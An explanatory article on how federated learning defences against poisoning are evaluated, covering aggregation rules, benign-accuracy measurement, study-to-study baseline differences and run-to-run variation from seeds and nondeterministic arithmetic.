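# Run-to-run variation in benign accuracy and the comparison of federated learning defences

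## What does it mean to say that a defence preserves accuracy?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. The owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. A central server coordinates them and keeps the shared model, called the global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the method under that name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues list Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and the credit-risk models of the Chinese bank WeBank among its uses in *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025).

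The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot directly check that a client trained honestly. A malicious client can send an update that damages the shared model, and researchers have proposed many defences against this. Designers of these defences commonly claim that when nobody attacks, the defended model is as accurate as an undefended one would have been. This claim compares two training runs, and its meaning depends on which runs they are, how the experimenter measured their accuracy, and how much two runs can differ by chance alone.

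### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds, often hundreds or thousands of them. In each round of federated averaging (FedAvg), the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current global model, a long list of numbers called parameters. Each selected client trains this model further on its own examples by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch, computes a small change to the parameters that would reduce the error on that batch, makes the change and goes on to the next batch. After a fixed number of passes through its data, the client sends back an update, the difference between its final parameters and the ones it received.

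The server then averages the updates, giving each client a weight proportional to its number of examples, and moves the global model by the result. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, write this step in a form equivalent to

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η · (Σ nₖΔₖ) / (Σ nₖ)

where wₜ is the global model at the start of round t, Δₖ is the update from client k, nₖ is the number of training examples that client k holds, and both sums run over the clients selected in that round. The factor η is the server's learning rate, which Sun and colleagues set to 1. If only two clients take part, one with 300 examples and one with 100, the first counts for three quarters of the average.

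"Ordinary averaging" sometimes means FedSGD, a simpler variant of this procedure in which each client computes and sends one gradient (the direction of a single training step) per round. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that about 40 per cent used FedSGD, which converges more slowly.

### Attacks, and the rules that replace the average

In a poisoning attack, the attacker controls some of the clients and either corrupts their training data or tampers with the updates they send. An untargeted attack aims to make the global model wrong as often as possible on all inputs. A targeted attack, or backdoor, aims to cause errors only on chosen inputs. Sun and colleagues give the example of a model that mistakes certain green cars for birds but classifies other cars correctly. Overall test accuracy is the natural measure of an untargeted attack's effect, but a successful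 backdoor may barely change it.

Plain averaging offers no protection. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single bad client can force any weighted average to any value it likes, provided it knows the other updates and its own weight is not zero. The proof takes one line. Suppose n clients count equally and the attacker wants the average to equal U. It sends n times U minus the sum of everyone else's updates, and the average comes out at U exactly. ("Byzantine" is a term from distributed computing for a machine that may behave in any way at all.)

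A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with a method that a few extreme updates can't shift as easily. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two such rules, both of which treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the clients' values for a parameter. The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of updates and f the assumed number of attackers, and it selects the update with the lowest total. With 100 clients and f set to 20, it uses the 78 nearest neighbours. Multi-Krum averages several updates with low totals, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine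 Learning*, report that practitioners often prefer it for its better results. Clipping, which Sun and colleagues tested, keeps the combining step but first shrinks any update longer than a threshold M to length M, so that no client can dominate the result by sending very large values.

A defence can change the training even when there is no attacker. Suppose five clients propose 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 for one parameter, and the last is an attacker. The mean is 22. The median is 3, and so is the trimmed mean if the server drops one value at each end. If the fifth client is instead honest but unusual and proposes 10, the mean becomes 4, while the median and the trimmed mean stay at 3. The honest 10 has no more effect on them than the attacker's 100 did. This example does not show that 4 would be the better value for the model, only that the defence changes the result.

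### Four cells and the measures built on them

An experiment can be run with or without the defence and with or without the attack, which gives four combinations. *FedSecurity* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of attacks and defences, covers all four in its first three experiments, which test attacks alone, then defences alone, then both together, with a run free of both as the reference. The table gives invented accuracies for the four combinations, as percentages of test examples classified correctly.

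| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defence off | 80.0 | 52.0 |
| Defence on | 79.2 | 76.0 |

The left-hand column shows benign accuracy, which is the test accuracy of the global model when no client attacked during training. It is 80.0% without the defence (the undefended baseline) and 79.2% with it (the defended baseline), so the accuracy loss from the defence is 0.8 percentage points (pp). Attack impact is the accuracy without the attack minus the accuracy with it, compared within a row so that the defence is the same in both. It is 28.0 pp without the defence and 3.2 pp with it.

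The defended model under attack is 80.0 − 76.0 = 4.0 pp less accurate than the undefended baseline. This gap is the sum of the accuracy lost to the defence itself (0.8 pp) and the defended attack impact (3.2 pp). If a study reports only one of these, the other could be large without the reader knowing. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), define attack impact as above, using the accuracy of the best global model over the whole training as the no-attack accuracy. Their main table lists the no-attack accuracy and attack impacts of seven robust rules but has no row for plain averaging. It therefore shows how much accuracy each rule loses under attack, but not how much is lost by using the rule in the first place.

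Attack impact can be badly misleading on its own. On a 100-class task called Purchase, Krum reached 62.1 per cent accuracy with no attacker. Under an attack that adds small amounts of noise to the updates, its accuracy rose to 77.9 per cent, an impact of −15.8 pp. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that the noise acted as a regulariser, a disturbance that happens to help training. Even this higher accuracy was 14 pp below the 91.9 per cent that Multi-Krum reached on the same task with no attack, although Krum would look like a very strong defence if judged by impact alone.

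Why care about fractions of a point in the left-hand column? Han and colleagues argue that attacks are infrequent in practice, and they call nearly all existing defences impractical because they lower accuracy even when no attack happens. "Nearly all" is a strong verdict to rest on one benchmark, but the invented numbers show why a small cost can matter. Suppose attackers strike in a share p of trainings. Average accuracy is 80.0 − 28.0p without the defence and 79.2 − 3.2p with it, and the two are equal when p is about 3.2 per cent. If attacks are rarer than that, the defence lowers accuracy on average. Move the defended baseline down by one point, to 78.2, and leave the other three cells alone: the break-even share more than doubles, to about 7 per cent. An error of one point in the measured cost could reverse the decision to deploy. (The calculation treats a point of accuracy as equally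 valuable everywhere, and an operator who fears one catastrophic failure would reasonably refuse to do so.)

### The fidelity requirement

People have worried that defences reduce accuracy for as long as the defences have existed. In a review published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, one of Krum's 2017 reviewers noted that it seemed to reach a higher error than averaging, and asked how large the gap could be and whether it was bounded.

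Yin and colleagues analysed learning across m machines that hold N examples each, where a fraction α of the machines are bad. For strongly convex problems, whose error surface is a single bowl, they showed that no algorithm can push its error below the order of α/√N + 1/√(Nm), and that the trimmed mean attains this order. With no bad machines, the first term vanishes and the second is the usual rate for learning from all Nm examples, so the trimmed mean preserves accuracy in the sense that it does not worsen the order of the error. But statements about order leave out constant factors and logarithms, and training a neural network is not a strongly convex problem, so the trimmed mean could lose a full percentage point of accuracy without contradicting the theorem.

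Sun and colleagues made the claim more directly, reporting from experiments that clipping and a little added noise reduced backdoor attacks "without hurting the overall performance". They trained on handwritten digits from 3,383 writers and judged the effect from accuracy curves plotted beside an unattacked baseline. In the body of the paper, they wrote slightly more cautiously that clipping had "almost no effect" on performance and that the noise did not harm it "much".

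*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) made the assurance an explicit design goal, called fidelity. In this defence, the server collects a small clean dataset of about 100 examples and trains on it in every round. It then weights each client's update by how closely its direction matches that of the server's own update. Fidelity requires the method to learn, when there is no attack, a global model "as accurate as" the one FedAvg learns. This allows no loss of accuracy relative to FedAvg, and the definition gives no margin within which a shortfall would still count as none.

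Cao and colleagues' definition of fidelity sets no margin, and they judged two reported gaps of 2 pp differently. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the share of test images misclassified without an attack was 0.16 for FedAvg and 0.18 for FLTrust. They considered these error rates similar and the goal met. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the error was 0.04 for FedAvg and 0.06 for the trimmed mean and the median, and they cited this as an example of existing rules doing worse than FedAvg. The different treatment is defensible, since two extra mistakes per hundred matter more when FedAvg makes only four. But that makes relative error the criterion, and the definition does not mention it. The true gaps may also differ, because the errors are rounded to two decimals and a reported gap of 0.02 could be anything between 1 and 3 pp.

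A softer form of the requirement is still in use. *FL-OA* (2026) proposes having an outside auditor check the updates. It lists fidelity among its design goals and explains it as accuracy "close to" that of averaging all the updates, again without specifying how close.

### Runs, seeds and spread

So far each cell has held one number, but the same experiment can give different results. A configuration is everything the experimenter chooses: the dataset, the scheme for splitting it among clients, the model, the algorithm, the learning rate, the number of rounds and the scoring rule. A run is one complete training of one configuration. Many things within a run are left to chance, including the initial parameter values, the clients picked in each round and the order of the examples. In a simulation, the partition, meaning which client gets which examples, is usually random too. The computer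 draws all these from random-number generators, each started from a number called its seed. A generator started from the same seed produces the same draws, but a new seed changes them and usually changes the final accuracy slightly.

As another invented example, suppose that five runs of the undefended configuration end at 79.3, 79.4, 80.1, 80.5 and 80.7 per cent. Their mean is 80.0, as in the table. Their standard deviation, which measures how far single runs typically lie from the mean, is about 0.63 pp. More runs would give a more precise estimate of the standard deviation but would not make it systematically smaller, because the underlying variation between runs does not depend on how many are carried out.

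The standard error shrinks as runs are added. It measures how far the mean of the runs is likely to be from the mean of infinitely many runs, and it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. For five runs with a standard deviation of 0.63 pp, it is 0.63/√5, or about 0.28 pp. Twenty runs with the same standard deviation would halve it. Some authors report the standard deviation after a "±" sign and others the standard error, so a reader who mistakes one for the other will misjudge the noise in a table of five-run averages by a factor of more than two.

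A confidence interval is a range around the mean, calculated from the standard error. For five runs, assuming roughly bell-shaped variation, the 95 per cent interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean, here from 79.2 to 80.8. If many experimenters each made five runs and computed an interval this way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true long-run mean. This interval is for the undefended baseline only. An interval for the accuracy lost under the defence would also depend on the spread of the defended runs.

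The accuracy with the defence was 79.2, and two of the five undefended runs ended at 79.3 and 79.4. If the experimenter had made only one undefended run and it had ended at 79.3, the measured accuracy loss would have been 0.1 pp instead of 0.8 pp, with no change to the defence.

### Two confounds

A confound is something other than the factor of interest that differs between the two things being compared and could by itself produce the observed difference. Two confounds could undermine any claim about how much a defence reduces accuracy.

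A difference in configuration can produce a gap between defended and undefended accuracy. If the two figures come from different studies, the gap includes the effect of every choice on which the studies differ, and such differences are common. *ByzFL* (2025), which introduces a software library for these experiments, describes a field without a standard benchmark, where researchers often test new defences in narrow settings. Even within one study, a single choice can change accuracy by more than a defence would plausibly reduce it. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's experiments with no attacker, the trimmed mean defence reached 67.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 with one neural network, AlexNet, and 75.5 per cent with another, VGG11, each trained at its own learning rate.

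The other source of difference is chance, which remains even when the configurations match perfectly. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested one attack on Multi-Krum with and without access to the honest clients' updates. The better-informed attacker should have done at least as much damage, but it did less (27.8 pp against 31.7). They attributed such anomalies to randomness, because they had restarted training for every figure with new initial parameters and possibly a new partition. The anomaly appeared even though each figure was an average over three runs.

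The two confounds need different remedies. Chance differences tend to average out over repeated runs, so an experimenter can reduce them by using more seeds. Repeating a comparison with mismatched configurations only gives a more precise estimate of a difference that still includes the effect of the mismatch.

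## Why do no-attack accuracies differ from one study to another?

Accuracies reported on the same dataset can differ by tens of percentage points between papers. In *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) list seven recent federated learning papers with CIFAR-10 results, which range from 37.69 to 88.47 per cent with a median of 72.42. The papers test different training methods and one includes runs under attack, so these figures are not undefended baselines. However, the attacked runs reached 61 to 64 per cent, well inside the range, so attacks did not create the spread. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such spreads to the skew of the data, the training budget and the choice of model. The number of training rounds alone can't explain the spread, because three of the seven papers report accuracy at round 100 and their figures still range from 38 to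 72 per cent.

### Two datasets and six baselines

Khan and colleagues provide a smaller and better documented case. They re-ran experiments from the 2023 study of FedRecover, a method for repairing a model after an attack, using the MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. The table gives the accuracies without an attack.

| Dataset | Set-up | Accuracy (%) |
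|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Original study, FedSGD, 2,000 rounds | 96 |
| MNIST | Re-run, FedSGD, 2,000 rounds | 92 |
| MNIST | Tuned FedAvg, 50 rounds | 98 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Re-run, FedSGD, 2,000 rounds | 75.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Tuned FedAvg | 87 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Trimmed mean, skew of the split varied | 84–89 |

The first two rows are nominally the same experiment, yet the re-run made twice as many errors. Khan and colleagues still describe their results as consistent with the original and as validating their implementation. That is reasonable for them, because they wanted to see whether FedRecover restores lost accuracy. But a 4 pp gap is far too wide for judging whether a defence lowers accuracy by 0.5 pp.

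The 98 per cent also appears to be a defended baseline, because it comes from a comparison in which the trimmed mean was switched on. A reader who treated the 96 per cent as its undefended counterpart would attribute the 2 pp gain to the trimmed mean, although the algorithm, the number of rounds and the tuning had also changed.

Khan and colleagues report in a footnote that they could not reach the published accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with the published learning rate of 0.0003, so they used 0.003 instead. They don't explain the discrepancy. The published rate could be a misprint, or the original description could have left out some other setting.

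Their paper names six pitfalls in the evaluation of defences: datasets that are too easy, data split too evenly among clients, slow algorithms, settings of limited scale, weak attacks, and reliance on overall accuracy. None of the six concerns repeated runs. The paper also reports no seeds, repeats or error bars for its own experiments, so readers cannot tell how much of the 4 pp gap on MNIST is chance.

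### The model, the images and the test set

Accuracy depends on the choice of network, which determines what the model can learn from the data within the training budget. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's experiments, for example, the accuracies of AlexNet and VGG11 differ by nearly 8 pp. One paper in Nguyen and colleagues' collection reports 75 to 83 per cent on CIFAR-10 after 500 rounds with ResNet-18, and 80 to 88 per cent with VGG-11.

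Before training, researchers may crop the images, rescale their pixel values (normalisation) and add altered copies to the training data (augmentation). Mistakes can also enter at this stage. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) reports 49 pairs of identical images in a collection of skin-lesion photographs. In 17 of those pairs, one copy was in the training data and the other in the test data. A model can classify such test images correctly because it has memorised the training copies. Removing the 17 duplicates changed the no-attack results by less than 0.16 points, so this fault was harmless, but a reader could not have known that beforehand.

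Two studies that both report "accuracy on MNIST" may use different test images. MNIST comes with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, but Khan and colleagues divided all 70,000 among 100 clients and split each client's share into training, test and validation data in the ratio 10:1:1, which leaves about 5,800 test images. For a model that is right 96 per cent of the time, the standard error from the choice of test images is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 5,800), or about 0.26 pp, compared with about 0.20 pp for 10,000 images. The same model's accuracy would therefore typically differ by about 0.3 pp between two test sets of these sizes.

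### Local steps, rounds and learning rate

Together, these three choices determine how far training gets. A client with 600 training images and a batch size of 32 contributes one step per round under FedSGD, but takes 19 steps per round under FedAvg even with a single pass through its data. After 50 rounds, the FedSGD model has taken 50 steps and each FedAvg client has taken 950, which is the main reason FedAvg needs fewer rounds.

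The learning rate scales each step. As long as the steps are small, gradient descent follows nearly the same path at any learning rate, and its position on that path depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Khan and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST for 2,000 rounds at 0.003, a product of 6. At the published rate of 0.0003, the product would be 0.6, and 2,000 rounds would train the model about as much as 200 rounds at 0.003. Their MNIST runs used 0.03 and had a product of 60. By this rough measure, they trained a tenth as much on Fashion-MNIST as on MNIST, though Fashion-MNIST is the harder dataset, which may be much of the reason FedSGD ended at 75.2 per cent while tuned FedAvg reached 87.

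If training stops before accuracy has levelled off, the result depends partly on training speed, so a defence that only slows training will seem to lower final accuracy. Malkani found this problem in FLamby, a benchmark of medical datasets divided among the hospitals or regions that collected them. Ordinary averaging had not converged by FLamby's default of 15 rounds for heart disease and 9 for skin lesions. Malkani therefore decided in advance to stop at the earliest round after which validation accuracy, averaged over 20 seeds, never falls more than half a point below its late-round average. This rule gave 106 rounds for heart disease and 101 for skin lesions.

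More local steps can change where training ends, as well as speed it up. Suppose the model has one parameter w, and two clients have the losses w²/2 and 3(w − 4)²/2. The sum of the losses is smallest at w = 3. If each client sends one gradient per round, training settles at 3, where the average gradient is zero. If each client instead minimises its own loss, the first returns 0 and the second returns 4. The server averages these to 2 in every round, and the total loss is 8 instead of 6. Real clients stop well before their own optimum, so the shift is smaller, but it grows with the number of local steps and with the difference between the clients' data.

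### The split and the share of clients

Most image datasets come in one piece, so the experimenter has to divide them among the clients. An even split gives every client a random sample of all classes. Experimenters often make a skewed split by drawing each client's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. The smaller α is, the more a client's data concentrate on a few classes. Another widely used scheme sorts the clients into groups and gives each group a fixed share of its data from one favoured class. That share is called the bias, and here a larger value means more skew.

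The two schemes produce different federations even when both are called "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed). Khan and colleagues plotted how each scheme divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients. Under the group scheme, clients had almost equal amounts of data and, except at the strongest bias, every client had every class. Under the Dirichlet scheme, both the amount of data and the number of classes varied widely between clients.

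The accuracy lost to skew depends on the rest of the set-up. Using the trimmed mean with no attack, Khan and colleagues saw Fashion-MNIST accuracy fall from 89 to 84 per cent as the bias rose from 0.1 to 0.9, and from 88 to 86 per cent as α fell from 0.5 to 0.1. Nguyen and colleagues cite a harsher case on MNIST. At round 100, the methods in one paper reached 94 to 99 per cent on an even split but 72 to 96 per cent when no client held more than two of the ten digits, so the method mattered as much as the split.

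The share of clients that take part in a round acts through sampling. If the server picks K of N clients at random, and the clients' updates to some parameter have variance σ², then the average of the chosen updates has variance

(σ²/K) · (N − K)/(N − 1)

around the average over everyone. With all clients present this is zero. With 10 clients out of 100, the standard deviation is 0.30σ, and with 50 it is 0.10σ. Skewed data make σ larger, so a small share of clients does the most harm when the split is uneven: the model moves towards whichever classes the chosen clients happen to hold, and the next group pulls it elsewhere. Only about a quarter of the 50 studies in Khan and colleagues' survey tested the setting typical of phones, in which a tiny fraction of a very large population takes part in each round. Their accuracies are poor predictions for the small federations that most other studies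 simulate, and the reverse holds too.

### Weights and scores

McMahan and colleagues' federated averaging weights each client by its number of examples, but many studies of attacks weight clients equally. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *BackFed* that both versions are called FedAvg, and chose equal weights for their benchmark. When weights depend on the number of examples, an attacker could gain influence by claiming to have more data than it does.

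Weighting clients by size instead of equally can change benign accuracy by several points. In the skin-lesion data that Malkani used, one centre holds 53.4 per cent of the training images. Weighting by size gives it that share of the average, while equal weighting gives it a sixth. With every hospital honest and no defence, weighting by size raised the score by 5.2 points on skin lesions and 3.4 on heart disease. The gain was only 0.6 points on a breast-cancer task, where the largest of six regions holds 29 per cent of the patients. On heart disease, accuracy at the worst-served hospital fell from 66.6 to 63.0 per cent even though the average rose.

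Studies report accuracy from different rounds of training. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used the best global model of the whole run, whereas Malkani averaged the last three evaluations. If accuracy has levelled off at 80 per cent and single evaluations vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.5 pp, the last evaluation averages 80 per cent. The best of 100 independent evaluations averages about 81.3 per cent, because the maximum of that many draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Accuracies in neighbouring rounds are similar, so the actual gain from choosing the best round is smaller, but it is still positive and increases as accuracy fluctuates more between rounds.

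Even for a single trained model, the reported accuracy depends on the formula used. Khan and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the images from every CIFAR-10 class except one and trained AlexNet on the rest. Overall accuracy was 68 per cent, only 3 percentage points below the result on the full data, but the average of the ten per-class accuracies was 52 per cent. The model did well on the common class and poorly on the others, which had little effect on overall accuracy because the common class made up a large share of the images counted.

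### Why no fixed correction will do

If each choice shifted accuracy by a fixed amount, a reader could correct one study's baseline to match another's. The benchmark FLPoison, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *SoK*, is a good place to check, because it runs two datasets, two algorithms and two splits in one code base. It covers 15 attacks and 17 defences. One algorithm is FedSGD. The other, FedOpt, lets clients train for several iterations per round and adds a server learning rate. Zhang and colleagues set that rate to 1 and weight clients equally, so FedOpt here amounts to unweighted federated averaging. The skewed split uses a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.5. These are the accuracies without an attack, in per cent:

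| Dataset and algorithm | Even split | Skewed split |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FedSGD | 96.9 | 93.7 |
| MNIST, FedOpt | 98.5 | 91.4 |
| CIFAR-10, FedSGD | 74.7 | 63.0 |
| CIFAR-10, FedOpt | 74–75 | 72–73 |

On MNIST, skew lowers accuracy by 3.2 pp under FedSGD and by 7.1 pp under FedOpt. On CIFAR-10, the larger drop is under FedSGD, at 11.7 pp, compared with only about 1 to 3 pp under FedOpt. Neither the effect of skew nor the effect of the algorithm can therefore be given as a single number that holds across these settings. The MNIST result also qualifies Khan and colleagues' finding that FedAvg beat FedSGD on every dataset, since FedSGD is more accurate on the skewed split. Training length differs as well. On CIFAR-10, FedSGD ran for 800 rounds of one local iteration and FedOpt for 500 rounds of five.

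Each figure in this table is an average over the defences in the benchmark, with no attacker present, so it is not an undefended baseline. A few bad defences can therefore produce a large drop. If 17 rules all reach 98.5 per cent and one of them then falls to 10 per cent, the accuracy of random guessing on a ten-class task, the average falls by about 5 pp. Two such failures would more than account for the 7.1 pp that FedOpt loses on MNIST, even with the other 15 rules unaffected. We cannot tell from the averages whether this happened.

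The defences did not all train under the same settings either. Some filter so strictly that they converge slowly on skewed data, so Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate for these. FoolsGold failed to run on CIFAR-10 in their tests against attacks. They don't say how many times they repeated each experiment. The no-attack column is meant to help readers judge how much an attack lowers accuracy across the defences as a group, and it is useful for that, but it can't show how much any one defence lowers accuracy by itself.

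### What counts as reproducing a baseline

Before testing any defence, Malkani tried to reproduce FLamby's published results for ordinary averaging, using FLamby's own hyperparameters. Few studies of defences report this step, and it shows how hard it can be to tell whether a reproduction has succeeded. The measure is accuracy for heart disease, balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) for skin lesions, and the C-index for breast cancer. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients whom the model ranks in the right order of risk, so guessing gives 0.5. Figures after "±" are standard deviations over seeds.

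| Task | Malkani | FLamby | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.748 ± 0.027 (5 seeds) | 0.748 ± 0.027 (5 seeds) | 0.000 |
| Breast cancer | 0.710 ± 0.196 (5 seeds) | 0.735 ± 0.175 (5 seeds) | −0.025 |
| Skin lesions | 0.615 (2 seeds) | 0.534 ± 0.114 (5 seeds) | +0.081 |

Malkani counts all three as reproduced because each new average lies within one standard deviation of the published average. The evidence for the three verdicts is very uneven.

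The heart-disease result is strong. The pooled accuracy matched seed by seed, so the spread between seeds drops out of the comparison altogether. An implementation with a real difference in its training would be very unlikely to hit five separate values. (The match is not perfect at every hospital: the averages for Cleveland and Hungary differ from FLamby's by 0.004 and 0.002.)

For skin lesions, the acceptance interval ran from 0.420 to 0.648, so an implementation 11 points better or worse than the original would have passed. The actual difference was 8.1 points, which would have clearly failed on heart disease, where it is three times the standard deviation. A criterion of this kind becomes easier to meet as the experiment becomes noisier, which is a flaw in a test of whether two pipelines agree. It can expose a gross error, such as a model that has learned nothing, but it cannot show that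 two baselines are equal to within the point or two that matters for a defence.

If the two sets of five breast-cancer runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between their average accuracies is √(0.196²/5 + 0.175²/5), or about 0.12, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.30 to +0.25. The data are compatible with no true difference and with a true gap of a quarter of the accuracy scale.

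The default learning rate of 0.1 caused this wide spread. When Malkani trained 20 seeds at that rate, with no attacker and no defence, 10 of them collapsed on the validation data. An average over such runs describes neither the collapsed runs nor the others. If half the runs ended at 0.50 and half at 0.85, for instance, the mean would be 0.675 and the standard deviation would be 0.175, the same as the published one. With five seeds, one more or one fewer collapse would move the mean by 0.07, nearly three times the difference between Malkani's result and FLamby's.

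Malkani then used only validation data to choose a learning rate of 0.003 and 243 rounds. The C-index of ordinary averaging, weighted by size, rose to 0.826, with a 95 per cent interval of ±0.003 over 20 seeds. The scoring also changed slightly, to count only pairs of patients from the same region, so the gain of about 0.09 over FLamby's figure is not due to training alone. But the scoring change cannot explain why the spread narrowed so much. At the default rate, a defence that limits the size of updates could have looked better than no defence just by preventing some of the collapses.

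### What shared code fixes, and what it leaves open

Benchmark suites are meant to remove these differences by having everyone run the same code. Dao and colleagues built BackFed, a suite for backdoor attacks, because earlier papers had used different values of α for the Dirichlet split (0.2, 0.5 or 0.9), different learning rates on clients and server, and different amounts of local training. They also found programming errors in published attacks. One attack clipped its altered images to a range that they say normalised images cannot have, and the attack became much weaker once they corrected this.

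BackFed supplies the datasets, splits, models and number of clients per round, and sets the server's learning rate to 0.1 for every defence that uses one. To get a proper defended baseline, it trains from scratch with each defence on and measures the no-attack accuracy. Two defences tested in BackFed therefore differ in far fewer ways than two tested in separate papers. Errors are also easier to find because many people read and run the same program.

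Even within BackFed, a defence's no-attack and attacked accuracies come from models with different training histories. For its attack experiments, BackFed starts from a model already trained with ordinary averaging, for 2,000 rounds on CIFAR-10, and trains it for another 300 rounds with the defence on before the attack begins. The no-attack accuracy comes from a model trained with the defence on throughout. Subtracting the attacked accuracy from it would mix the effect of the attack with the effect of the different training history.

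Separate suites also need not agree with each other. The next table compares CIFAR-10 set-ups from two benchmarks and from Khan and colleagues' re-evaluation.

| | Khan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues (FLPoison) | Dao and colleagues (BackFed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
| Clients per round | All 100 | All 20 | 10 of 100 |
| Rounds before any attack | None | None | 2,000, then 300 with the defence |
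| Server learning rate | 1 | 1 | 0.1 for defences that use one |
| Skewed split | Dirichlet or group scheme | Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | Dirichlet, α = 0.5 |

FLPoison and BackFed use the same dataset, network and value of α, but their baselines are not interchangeable. Blades, a suite for defences and untargeted attacks that Li and colleagues published in 2024, adds another standard. Malkani notes that Blades tests defences on synthetic splits, so even if its users' results agreed perfectly, they would be weak evidence about a federation of four hospitals.

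Using the same configuration for every defence can also be unfair. A learning rate that suits plain averaging may be too high or too low for a rule that discards most of the updates. Zhang and colleagues sensibly lowered the rate for slow defences, but this changed the defence and the learning rate together. Keeping the rate fixed would have isolated the effect of the defence, but under settings that nobody would choose for it. Shared code lets readers see such decisions, but it does not establish which choice is right.

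A single run is not sufficient even when two studies use the same initial weights and hyperparameters. Malkani's breast-cancer runs matched FLamby's in both, but small differences in batch order were enough to change which seeds collapsed.

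## Why do repeated runs of one experiment end at different accuracies, and by how much?

A federated training run involves thousands of random choices, and changing almost any of them changes the final accuracy. The size of the change depends on which choices differ and how the data are split. When one computer trains a good network on all of CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs is commonly between 0.15 and 0.3 percentage points. With ten clients and strongly skewed data, it can be about 2 points, and redistributing the same images among the clients can change accuracy by 15 points.

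### Where chance enters a run

Most simulations randomly partition the data among clients, then randomly initialise the network's weights. In every round, the server selects clients at random, and each selected client shuffles its examples into batches and often randomly flips or crops the images.

A seed can in principle fix all these draws, but a single seed set at the start often fails when clients train in parallel. Suppose clients A and B share a generator whose next two numbers are 7 and 2. Whichever client's program runs slightly ahead gets the 7, and the other gets the 2. If the order changes between runs, each client shuffles its data differently, even though the generator produces the same sequence. *BlazeFL* (Azuma and Nishio, 2026), a program for simulating federated learning on one machine, avoids this by giving every client its own generator.

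Two sources of variation remain even if every client receives the same random numbers. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many small processing units and may add their partial results in whatever order they arrive. The server may likewise add the client updates in the order the clients finish. Because a computer rounds after every addition, the order can change the total.

### Why the order of addition matters

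Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total when a computer rounds after each step. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, the first sum is 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives 100.4 again, which it also rounds to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

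Neural networks usually train with 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven significant digits, so the errors are far smaller than in this example, but they still occur. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) fixed all the seeds and computed the standard deviation of 100 random numbers on a GPU. The result varied between runs on the same machine with the same software, which they attribute to the changing order of the additions.

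### How training amplifies a tiny difference

A difference in the seventh digit is harmless unless it grows, and whether it grows depends on the shape of the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. For example, with a single parameter w, a learning rate of 0.1 and the bowl-shaped loss w², the gradient is 2w, so each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 0.8. Two copies of this model that start a tiny distance apart therefore move closer together at every step.

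On the loss −w², which is a ridge, the gradient is −2w and each step multiplies w by 1.2. After 100 steps, the distance between the two copies is about 80 million times larger, so a gap of 0.0000001 has become a gap of 8. A real loss does not fall for ever, so the growth eventually stops, but by then the copies may be heading for different solutions. The loss of a neural network has millions of parameters and curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others.

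In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 twice. The only difference between the runs was the last binary digit of one weight. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data (an epoch), 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, after 500 epochs, both had reached about 90 per cent and were about 0.1 percentage points apart.

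The two accuracies converged again, but the models may still differ. When Summers and Dinneen repeated the one-digit change in 100 runs, the standard deviation of final accuracy was 0.21 pp, yet two models gave different answers on 10.6 per cent of the test images on average. The models made different mistakes, but nearly the same number of them.

Linear models, whose loss has no ridges, behaved as the bowl example predicts. After a one-digit change, training followed almost exactly the same course and no test prediction changed. Adding one fully connected hidden layer was enough to produce a standard deviation of 0.28 pp in accuracy.

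### The same seed with different results

Azuma and Nishio measured how much setting a random seed reduces the variation between runs of a federated simulation. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, gave each client images from only two of the ten classes, and ran federated averaging for five rounds with up to 32 clients training in parallel. They repeated each set-up ten times.

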